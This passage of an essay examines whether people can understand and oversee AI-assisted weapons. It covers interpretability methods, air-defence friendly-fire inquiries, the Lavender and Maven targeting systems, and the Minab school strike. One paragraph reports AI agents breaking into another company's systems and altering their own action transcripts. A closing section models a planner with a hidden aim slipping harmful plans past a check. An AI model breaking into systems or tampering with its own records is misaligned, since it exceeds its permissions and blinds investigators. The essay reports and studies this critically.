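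Translation takes a lot of computation because it produces hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it reads. If a planning agent wrote 500 fragments of reasoning and each translation took 200, translating the activation at every fragment would take 100,000 fragments. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that needs less computation, a "lens" that picks out concepts a model is ready to put into words. An improved version, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe as preliminary in *Circuits Updates*, needs only one fixed calculation per layer. It might run fast enough for live use, but it gives isolated words, and the lieutenant would have to guess how they fit together.

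Several of these methods also depend on the weapon containing a language model. The network that steers a drone writes no reasoning, so engineers can't use a hint test on it. They also can't turn a copy of it into a translator, because it has never produced a sentence. They would have to connect it to a separate language model and then show that the combination described the drone's activations correctly. Heat maps and probes don't need a language model. All the methods that read activations need access to the model's internals, which an army may not get if it rents the model from a company.

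After an incident, investigators have more time but may lack the evidence. Henry recounts how two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7 per cent of those it evaluated. METR couldn't question the main model because OpenAI said the model was no longer available, even to OpenAI's own researchers.

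An army could avoid some of this by keeping an exact copy of the software and a record of its inputs for every mission. Investigators could then rerun the decision, read the activations, and remove the warm hay or the commander's opinion from the inputs to see what changes. However, the records could be lost if the drone is destroyed.

None of the experiments above used a weapon, and there seems to be no published faithfulness test of a weapon in service, though armies or manufacturers may have done such tests in secret. The closest work is a 2023 study by Weijie Li and colleagues of networks that identify tanks and other vehicles in MSTAR, a public set of radar images that the US military collected in the 1990s. They measured how much each region of an image contributed to the result by averaging the change in the network's score when they added that region to different combinations of the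 others. The vehicles contributed, but so did the ground around them, because the background differed from one type of vehicle to another. Such a network could fail in new surroundings, like the forest-trained targeting model in the desert.

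## Official investigations of air-defence accidents

Military investigators have reconstructed what several air-defence crews saw on their screens before they shot down the wrong aircraft. Four kinds of failure can produce such a mistake. At the bridge, the robot could mislabel a farmer's truck as a tank, or the lieutenant could misread a correct label. The robot could fire when the lieutenant had only ordered it to get ready. Or the screen could show the right information, but the lieutenant could have only two seconds to look at it.

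### What the crew of the Vincennes saw

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the U.S. Department of Defense published its report as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The report is unusually detailed because the ship's computers had recorded the radar data and many of the crew's button presses.

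The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missiles. Aegis could track many aircraft at once but could not identify their type, so the crew had to. The captain and senior officers sat in front of four large screens, which showed each aircraft as a symbol and could add its label, course, speed and distance. The screens could not show live altitude, so to find out whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to select it and watch a number on a small text display.

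The crew also used identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ship sends a radio query and a device on the aircraft replies with a code. Any aircraft can reply in what the Navy called mode III, but only military aircraft use mode II. The airliner replied in mode III throughout its flight. But the ship's identification supervisor saw a mode II code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced a possible F-14.

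Fogarty concluded that the mode II code had come from another source, probably a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas airport. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the airliner, but the supervisor's IFF panel kept receiving signals from around the airport, because its operator had to move the reception area by hand. The weather that day also helped the signal travel further than usual. The main computers never attached a mode II code to the airliner.

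Another crew member then typed "F-14" beside the symbol on the large screen. The label was a colleague's guess, but it would have looked much like information from Aegis to anyone who looked up after that.

### A climbing airliner reported as diving

When the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, the sailor who coordinated tactical information began reporting over the ship's internal circuit that it was descending, although the sailor's console displayed the correct altitude. The tapes show that the airliner was then at about 11,000 feet and climbing, and that it had reached almost 13,000 feet when the captain fired.

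A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment". Once the sailor was sure that an F-14 was attacking, stress may have led the sailor to distort information that didn't fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the sailor had mixed up altitude and range or had read out ranges that others took for altitudes. This seems plausible because the range was falling from 15 miles to 10 while the altitude was between 11,000 and 13,000 feet, so someone who heard "twelve, eleven, ten" could easily have thought the aircraft was diving.

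A change of track number may have added to the confusion. Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474 and soon changed this to 4131. Four minutes later, one operator briefly selected 4474, which by then belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner's speed as about 445 or 450 knots, but it was about 380. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up between tracks on the data link, so the match with the other aircraft's speed may be a coincidence.

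The captain's air-defence adviser had the correct altitude on another console but passed on the false report without checking it. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn to bring the other to bear had thrown books and equipment off the desks. The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes 40 seconds after first learning of a possible air threat. In that time, an officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement.

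The crew also misread the airliner's silence as a sign of hostility when it didn't answer their repeated warnings on the distress frequencies. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency, since they were busy with the climb and with two air traffic control centres. The warnings also didn't make clear which aircraft they were for. The robot at the bridge had the same problem with the lieutenant's silence, but in this case both sides were human.

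The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, were tracking the same aircraft. Some of them recognised it as a regular passenger flight, and their captain judged it harmless, partly because of its course and lack of military radar signals. The judgement was easier on the Sides because the airliner wasn't heading towards it.

### What the investigation blamed

Fogarty found no negligence. He believed the captain had acted prudently on the information available, and that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly towards a battle. He also found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

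The officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a dive might have been pivotal and issued the air-defence adviser a letter of censure. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any single piece of information would have changed the outcome, and the Secretary of Defense had the letter withdrawn. No one can test which of them was right, but Crowe's view seems too dismissive, because Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

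Saying that Aegis "worked as designed" is also a limited defence, because the design made the crew's two main errors easier to make. Fogarty recommended that the large screens be able to show altitude and that the IFF panel follow whichever aircraft its operator selects. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

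### The Tornado that matched a missile's profile

Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing its crew of two. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

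The Patriot battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. Patriot's computer classified missiles partly by flight path and partly by the lack of a reply to its identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. Programmers had based the criteria on many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, which made them so broad that a Tornado aircraft starting its descent met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was thought to have.

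A working IFF system would still have prevented the attack, but the Tornado's had failed, probably because it had lost power, and nothing in the cockpit showed this. The battery could also have checked for a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. As a result, the crew could reach their headquarters only by a radio relay through another battery, and had poor information about what else was in the sky.

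The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, thought this way of operating suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for Iraq. Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

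When real targets are so rare, even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it detects all nine missiles and misidentifies one friendly flight in a thousand as a missile. It would raise 41 false alarms and 9 real ones, so 82 per cent of its alarms would be wrong. In a heavy attack with 900 missiles and the same flights, only about 4 per cent would be wrong. How much crews could sensibly trust the same software would therefore vary from war to war.

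Patriot's friendly-fire rate depends on whether one counts by flights or by engagements. Its units shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. But they made only 11 engagements in all, so the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the rate at 18 per cent.

The board also found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It recommended that operators have more control over Patriot's main actions, which would require new software, displays and training.

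### An order to get ready that fired a missile

The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later led the Army's efforts to make Patriot operators more alert.

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with the operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless the operator stops it. (The British summary describes the attack on the Tornado as the crew's decision, while Hawley implies that the system was in automatic mode, so it is unclear whether the crew ordered that launch or failed to stop it.)

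After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired. They left it in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made the launchers ready. Then electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," and the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the officer wanted only to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode.

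The interceptor had its own radar for the last part of its flight. It searched for a missile, found none, and hit the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft. Neither Hawley nor the Defense Science Board's summary says how many seconds the crew had.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at headquarters because it judged that there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight. The safeguard that gave commanders a second look was poor, because they couldn't prepare the launchers without also giving permission to fire.

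### Why crews trusted Patriot

Hawley traces the trouble to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard's, although Patriot works in lower, busier skies where misidentification is much more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode.

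In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control every step. The Army was very pleased with the results. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no accident forced anyone to take them seriously. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that the Army was relying too heavily on automatic mode. The Army instead cut crews' training and experience, and taught what its own investigators later criticised as rote drills. According to a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied".

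The display may have encouraged this trust, a form of automation bias. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's screen showed the computers' conclusions as icons. The crew could see a missile icon, but not that the Tornado had only just met some very broad criteria.

Hawley's account deserves some caution because it partly vindicates his own warnings. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system. Hawley doesn't want to abolish automatic mode. In a large missile attack, operators who distrusted it could respond too slowly.

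After 2003 the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It added oversight of decisions to fire, put similar incidents into training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 it had not made training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became expert. Similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

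### The Gettysburg and its missing replies

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also uses Aegis, fired at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew mistook them for anti-ship missiles launched by the Houthis, who had attacked the ships that night. The crew of one jet ejected before a missile hit it. The other missile passed a plane's length or two behind the second jet.

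U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the accident mainly to a lack of joint training and cohesion, and to the crew's failure to back one another up. The full investigation, quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, also describes an IFF system that failed intermittently in several ways, sometimes showing out-of-date information. The crew on duty didn't know that it wasn't working. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that observers on the ship thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that someone had tagged the two jets "unknown" rather than "friendly".

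An aircraft may not return an IFF reply because it is hostile, because its own IFF has failed, as the Tornado's had, or because the ship's IFF has failed. A crew that believes its own IFF is working will consider only the first two explanations, and this crew also expected no more friendly jets. A warning that the ship's IFF was down might have helped them more than any explanation of why Aegis was tracking an object.

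Lack of time is a weaker excuse here than on the Vincennes. After the first report of an engagement, an officer monitoring the battle gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, even though a voice on the radio had said "Stop shooting at us." Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the investigators' conclusion that people across the carrier's group had enough information and time to prevent the accident. The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

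### Four failures in four accidents

| Case | Wrong machine output | Correct output misread | Human purpose not conveyed | No time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | None found in the radar data | Rising altitude reported as falling | IFF panel stayed on the airport after its operator selected the airliner | About 3 min 40 s, during a gun battle |
| Tornado, 2003 | Aircraft classified as a missile | No sign of this | Criteria much broader than the Iraqi threat | About one minute |
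| F/A-18, 2003 | Track of a missile that didn't exist | No sign of this | Order to get ready caused a launch | Not stated |
| F/A-18, 2024 | IFF information missing or out of date | Other evidence of friendly jets missed | No sign of this | Investigators found enough time |

Some of these entries are debatable. The IFF panel on the Vincennes correctly displayed a signal it had received, so one could also call the supervisor's mistake a misreading. Time is also hard to separate from attention. The captain's adviser needed only a second or two to read the altitude, but first had to realise it was worth checking.

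Sorting the failures is still useful because they need different remedies. Showing altitude on the large screens would have helped the Vincennes crew, but not the officer in the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, who needed to know what the order would do. A read-back such as "launchers will fire when ready" might have been enough.

None of these accidents involved a learned policy. Patriot classified targets by criteria programmers had written, and anyone with the manual could have worked out that making the launchers ready in automatic mode would fire them. The system was still opaque to the officer who gave the order. The written rules were more useful after the accident, when the British inquiry could identify the criteria the Tornado had met and recommend tighter ones. With a learned policy, investigators would have had to search the network for the cause, using the imperfect methods described in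 the previous section.

### What accident investigations miss

The main weakness of this evidence is that investigators study disasters and seldom study uneventful successes. Suppose Patriot's software had misclassified 50 friendly flights in 2003 and crews had caught 48 of the errors, which would be an excellent record for human supervision. If the software had misclassified only two flights and crews had caught neither error, human supervision would look useless. The same two aircraft would have been shot down in either case, and the published reports don't give the number of errors that crews caught.

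Studying one kind of disaster can also encourage the opposite kind. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Navy then stressed to its captains that they didn't have to wait to be shot at before firing, and Fogarty listed the Stark among the influences on the captain of the Vincennes. After the second Patriot accident, the Air Force stopped batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for batteries to get permission, and that luckily no more came.

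Witnesses' memories are also unreliable. One member of the Vincennes crew remembered the airliner at 7,800 feet and 6 miles away. It was at that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as the wreckage fell. The first official statements described a fast, diving aircraft outside its normal air corridor, and the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists how Fogarty's findings contradicted them. Without the tapes, the dive might well have remained in the official account.

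Even the tapes didn't record what the captain and the air-defence adviser had selected on their consoles, and Fogarty never received the airliner's flight recorder from Iran. The armed forces also investigated themselves in most of these cases and kept some of their findings secret. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and the Navy blacked out many of the conclusions about the Gettysburg.

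## Reports from the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Military investigators can order witnesses to talk and can usually get some recordings, but journalists covering recent wars can seldom do either. They rely mostly on soldiers and officials who will speak only anonymously, so readers have to consider who is making each claim and what that person could have seen.

### Gaza: Lavender and the 20-second check

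In April 2024, +972 Magazine published the best-known account of a targeting system in Gaza, by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the army used a decision-support system called Lavender to pick out suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

The officers said engineers trained Lavender on data about known militants. It learned to look for features they shared, such as changing phones often or being in a WhatsApp group with another militant. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The army chose the cut-off, and a lower cut-off produced more targets. At its peak the list had 37,000 names.

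One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, slightly less time than the students in the vehicle experiments had to make a much simpler choice. The main check was that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This could reveal that a militant's phone had passed to his wife, but not that it had passed to his brother. It also couldn't screen out the police officers, rescue workers and relatives of militants whose communication patterns, according to the officers, resembled those of militants.

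The officers didn't have to examine why Lavender had picked someone or look at the raw intelligence, so it is hard to judge how opaque the software itself was. Even if it had displayed good reasons, they would have made little difference to an officer with 20 seconds and no instruction to read them.

About two weeks into the war, Abraham reported, intelligence staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right in about 90 per cent of cases. The army then approved Lavender's lists for general use. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. That figure doesn't measure wrongful deaths, because the army didn't attack everyone on the list, and its attacks, often on family homes, also killed people who were never on it. The 90 per cent figure also depends on who counts as a militant, which one of Abraham's sources called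 "a vague boundary".

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently.

This dispute is partly about words, since one person might call a program that combines several sources a database and another might call it AI. But the two sides also contradict each other about prediction, and some evidence contradicts the military. The Guardian found video of a 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, who described using machine learning and a list of known Hamas members to find others. The lecturer also stressed that people made the decisions.

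The officers were describing how long the examination of each target took, so their account is compatible with the rule that analysts must examine every target. But the six chose to talk to a magazine critical of the army and may not be typical, and no outsider has been able to check their memories against the system's logs.

### Ukraine: drones that lose their pilot

In Ukraine, a pilot typically flies a small explosive drone by watching video from its camera. The radio link often fails in the last few hundred metres, because the drone drops behind trees or flies into the jamming around its target. Engineers on both sides have therefore added software that can finish the attack. The pilot marks a vehicle in the video. The software stores the vehicle's appearance, then finds the closest match in each new frame and steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails.

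In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, Kateryna Bondar estimated that such software raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Bondar drew on interviews with Ukrainian developers and soldiers, who know the drones well but have reasons to praise them.

When the link fails, the pilot knows which vehicle the drone is meant to hit and why, but gets no new information after that. A drone 400 metres from its target and flying at 20 metres a second will be on its own for 20 seconds. If a civilian car pulls up beside the target in that time, or the software switches to a similar vehicle nearby, the pilot can't see it or call off the attack. The pilot may never learn what the drone hit unless another drone is filming. So even a pilot who understands the drone quite well may be unable to predict the result.

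The pilot chose the particular vehicle, so the drone isn't an autonomous weapon in the sense used here and is closer to a guided missile. Both armies can also avoid jamming by controlling drones through a long optical fibre, though the fibre limits their range and can snag.

Other reports describe software that does more. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in lorries. Its security service, the SBU, said that some had lost their signal and continued along planned routes with the help of AI. The same month, Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and choose targets by itself. The agency was well placed to identify the drone's parts because it could take captured ones apart, but finding out how often the V2U had chosen its own target would have been much harder.

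In August 2026 Andrew Kramer reported in the New York Times that a drone "guided entirely by A.I." had killed three Ukrainians. That phrase could describe a drone that flew itself to a target a person had chosen, or an autonomous weapon, which would also have found the target itself.

Matviyuk, a Ukrainian developer at the drone company Aero Center, is less impressed with automatic targeting, and told Air Force Times that it captures fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. This is more credible because drone companies usually have a reason to exaggerate what their software can do. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian developer also sees a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in an American strike on a school in Iran, though the evidence about that strike points mainly to a different problem.

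### What AI did in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. The main American targeting software was the Maven Smart System, decision-support software built by Palantir and powered partly by Anthropic's Claude. According to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance while the US planned the campaign. The AI tools also evaluated strikes afterwards. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said Maven also helped choose the weapons.

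Commanders could use a dashboard that merged data from surveillance, logistics, sensors and intelligence. The public doesn't know whether it also showed why one target ranked above another.

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The first day's total averages about one target every 86 seconds, but this doesn't show how long people had to check each one, because many analysts worked at the same time and the Israeli military has described "thousands of hours" of preparation by the two countries. The actual review times remain secret.

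Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that AI tools could cut hours or days of work to seconds, but that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. In May, Stanley (2026) told Congress on the Pentagon's behalf that the campaign was proving the power of AI-enabled warfare, and that the question was no longer "whether it works". The number of strikes suggests that the software saved a great deal of work, but it is not evidence that the targets were the right ones.

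### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children. Airwars puts the death toll between 157 and 168. Iranian state media have given several figures, some higher.

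The Pentagon has not published its findings, so the official account is known only through leaks. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. American forces were attacking a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, using coordinates that Central Command officers had created from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Two sources gave a similar account in CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the military had then opened a formal investigation.

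Some public evidence doesn't depend on these officials. Eight munitions experts told The Washington Post that a video appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. President Trump nonetheless said in June, "I don't think it was us." In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon still hadn't released them in late November.

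The school building was once part of the base. By 2026 there had been several chances to correct the record.

| When | Evidence that the site had changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | Satellite images showed a new wall and separate entrances | A surveillance tool picked up the changes, but they never reached the target database |
| By 2017 | Google Earth showed an outdoor play area | The database remained out of date |
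| About 2019 | An analyst identified the building as a school | The finding didn't reach the people developing targets |
| Before the strike | Warnings in the targeting software that intelligence was years old | Senior commanders bypassed them |

The Washington Post and outside experts dated the wall and the play area from satellite images, and a US official told Associated Press about the analyst. The other two entries, on the surveillance tool and the warnings, come from anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their account. Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two of the sources said commanders had ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

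Checking the list of places that American forces must not attack might have revealed the mistake, but the list was out of date too. Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told Associated Press that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's staff cuts had stopped the centre's work on updating it.

### What outdated intelligence explains

The old data can explain this strike, whether or not the software's reasoning was hard to understand. Suppose Maven had shown its full reasoning for attacking the building, which was that the target database listed it as part of a naval base. That explanation would have been clear and would have accurately described the software's reasoning, but the building was a school. The people checking the target needed a newer photograph more than a better explanation of the software.

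If CNN's sources are right, the targeting software even displayed the most useful fact, the age of the intelligence. Commanders appear to have bypassed warnings they could understand. It's not clear whether the software that gave the warnings was Maven.

Much of the later reporting blames people rather than AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributes that view to its sources, and Lawfare also argues that the use of AI in targeting wasn't the problem. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post they would be surprised if the building hadn't already been on a target list, since the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades.

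Maven may still have played a part. Planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and it isn't clear whether the school was among them. Maven may have suggested the building, raised its priority or passed on an old entry. O'Connor lists "over-reliance on AI" among the reported causes, but names no source and doesn't say what anyone relied on it to do. The evidence that old data was a cause is much stronger.

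AI could also have contributed indirectly, by speeding up the campaign. Three people familiar with the vetting process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been checked again because of the operation's speed and scale. If Maven made that speed possible, people may have had less time to find the mistake, even if the system handled the record as designed. But the strike came within hours of the war's start, so any rush to check this building probably happened during the planning. Commanders also chose how quickly to attack, and could have left the older targets for later.

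Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old and measure object recognition, so they don't help much in explaining the mistake in Minab, which seems to have begun with a database entry that already listed the site as military.

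According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, some targeting experts hope to compare target lists automatically with services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancies to a person. Such a program could have flagged the play area nine years before the war and might have prevented the strike. But commanders in a hurry could have bypassed this warning too.

### The September hearing and the case for human judgment

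On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Its five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. The commission also added Abraham's article on Lavender and Kramer's report from Ukraine to the record. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that the witnesses' main concern was that human approval may not be enough to keep humans in control of decisions made with AI.

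Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, one of the witnesses, later made a similar argument to O'Connor. Feldstein called the time operators have to review intelligence "exceedingly small" and expected mistakes to follow. Feldstein also warned that flaws in a system's design can have outsized effects, because the software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. This is a reasonable worry, but Feldstein didn't give a figure for the review time.

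Matthew Fecteau, a US Army lieutenant colonel who works with AI, had made the opposing case in Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026). Fecteau argues that Maven only sorts and ranks information, while analysts verify the intelligence, legal teams review the proposed strike and a commander decides. Army doctrine makes commanders the final authority on targets and acceptable risk. Fecteau thinks people also validated the Minab strike, using satellite images and intelligence reviews, and that flawed intelligence was a more likely cause than AI.

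A former senior defence official described a similar process to The Washington Post, adding that approval usually comes from a three-star commander or higher. So there is good reason to think that people approved the strike, but doctrine only sets out what they should do. Reviewers may have looked at recent satellite images and missed a school with its own wall, entrance and play area, in which case their review was a weak safeguard. Or they may have relied on old images, which would have had the same fault as the database they were checking.

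Fecteau also accepts part of the critics' argument, warning that recommendations can seem so certain that people agree with them instead of challenging them. This is a form of automation bias. The two sides therefore disagree less about who gives final approval than about how carefully people check a target before giving it. In the Minab case, nobody has published how long the reviewers spent, what they looked at or who approved the target.

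Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, wants governments to redesign oversight for AI-assisted targeting. Neither argument requires proof that Maven chose the school.

### No comparison without the software

The most useful evidence about Minab would be Maven's logs and the records of the human review. They could show whether Maven suggested the school, what appeared on the screen and how long each person looked at it. Interviews could help explain why commanders bypassed the warnings. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command has restricted what investigators learned from their own interviews to a handful of officers.

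Without these records, readers depend on people who may want to blame others. An intelligence official might emphasise the commanders' haste, and a commander might emphasise the poor database. Someone who worked on Maven would have reason to blame both. Several anonymous sources can agree because they saw the same thing, or because they all heard the same briefing. They may still be right, and the satellite images support the main account, but details such as why the warnings were ignored are less certain.

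Even a full account of Minab couldn't show whether AI makes such mistakes more common. Long before they had this software, militaries killed civilians they had misidentified, as the crew of the Vincennes did. To measure the software's effect, someone would have to compare the campaign with the same war fought without it.

They would also have to decide whether to measure the error rate or the number of mistaken attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that an army without AI attacks 1,000 targets and 5 are mistakes. With AI it attacks 13,000, and 26 are mistakes. The error rate has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent, but the number of mistaken attacks has risen more than fivefold. Supporters of the software could accurately cite the fall in the rate, while critics could accurately cite the rise in the number.

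Armies could run a smaller comparison themselves by planting some schools and clinics in an old target list, giving the list to two teams, only one of which has the software, and counting how many of the planted sites each team catches. They could also examine what they hit in real campaigns. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that an army that doesn't assess the effects of its operations can't know whether its AI tools are making things better or worse.

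The United States has a standard procedure that could supply some of this evidence. In its third stage, analysts go back over all the satellite images and other intelligence about a strike. Cohen reported that this stage had not begun for Minab by early July, more than four months after the attack. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace this stage and had taken longer because the failures went back years.

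## Legal and ethical arguments over how much understanding is needed

Even complete records of the Minab strike wouldn't show what the people who approved it should have known about their software. The laws of war set three relevant duties. Commanders must direct attacks only at military targets (distinction). They must not attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military gain (proportionality). They must take feasible steps to check the target and limit civilian harm (precautions).

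All three duties depend on what a commander can foresee, so the weapon must be somewhat predictable. Scientists, philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether the commander must also understand why it acts as it does.

### A munitions store near a hospital

In *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra* (2026), the Italian edition of an essay for MIT Technology Review, the neuroscientist Uri Maoz argues that human control of AI warfare is an illusion because nobody fully understands how the AI works. In his example, an AI system proposes to hit a munitions store and predicts a high chance of success because the munitions will explode. The operator sees a legitimate target and approves, unaware that the system's plan also relies on the explosions damaging a nearby hospital, which would draw emergency crews away and let the fire spread. Maoz concludes that armies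 should test what AI systems intend as well as how well they perform.

The operator could refuse this strike without knowing anything about the system's aims. Knowing that the explosions would reach the hospital would be enough, and the duty to take precautions already requires someone to check whether they would.

The planning software's aim matters more over many strikes. Suppose a separate program checks every plan for damage to hospitals and misses 1 harmful plan in 20. The number of harmful plans that get through then depends heavily on how many the planning software produces.

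| In 1,000 missions | Planner indifferent to hospitals | Planner that gains from damaging them |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that would damage a hospital | 20 | 600 |
| Harmful plans that the check misses | 1 | 30 |

The check is equally accurate in both cases, but 30 times as many harmful plans get past it when the planner has a reason to produce them. An army that knew only the check's accuracy would badly underestimate the danger.

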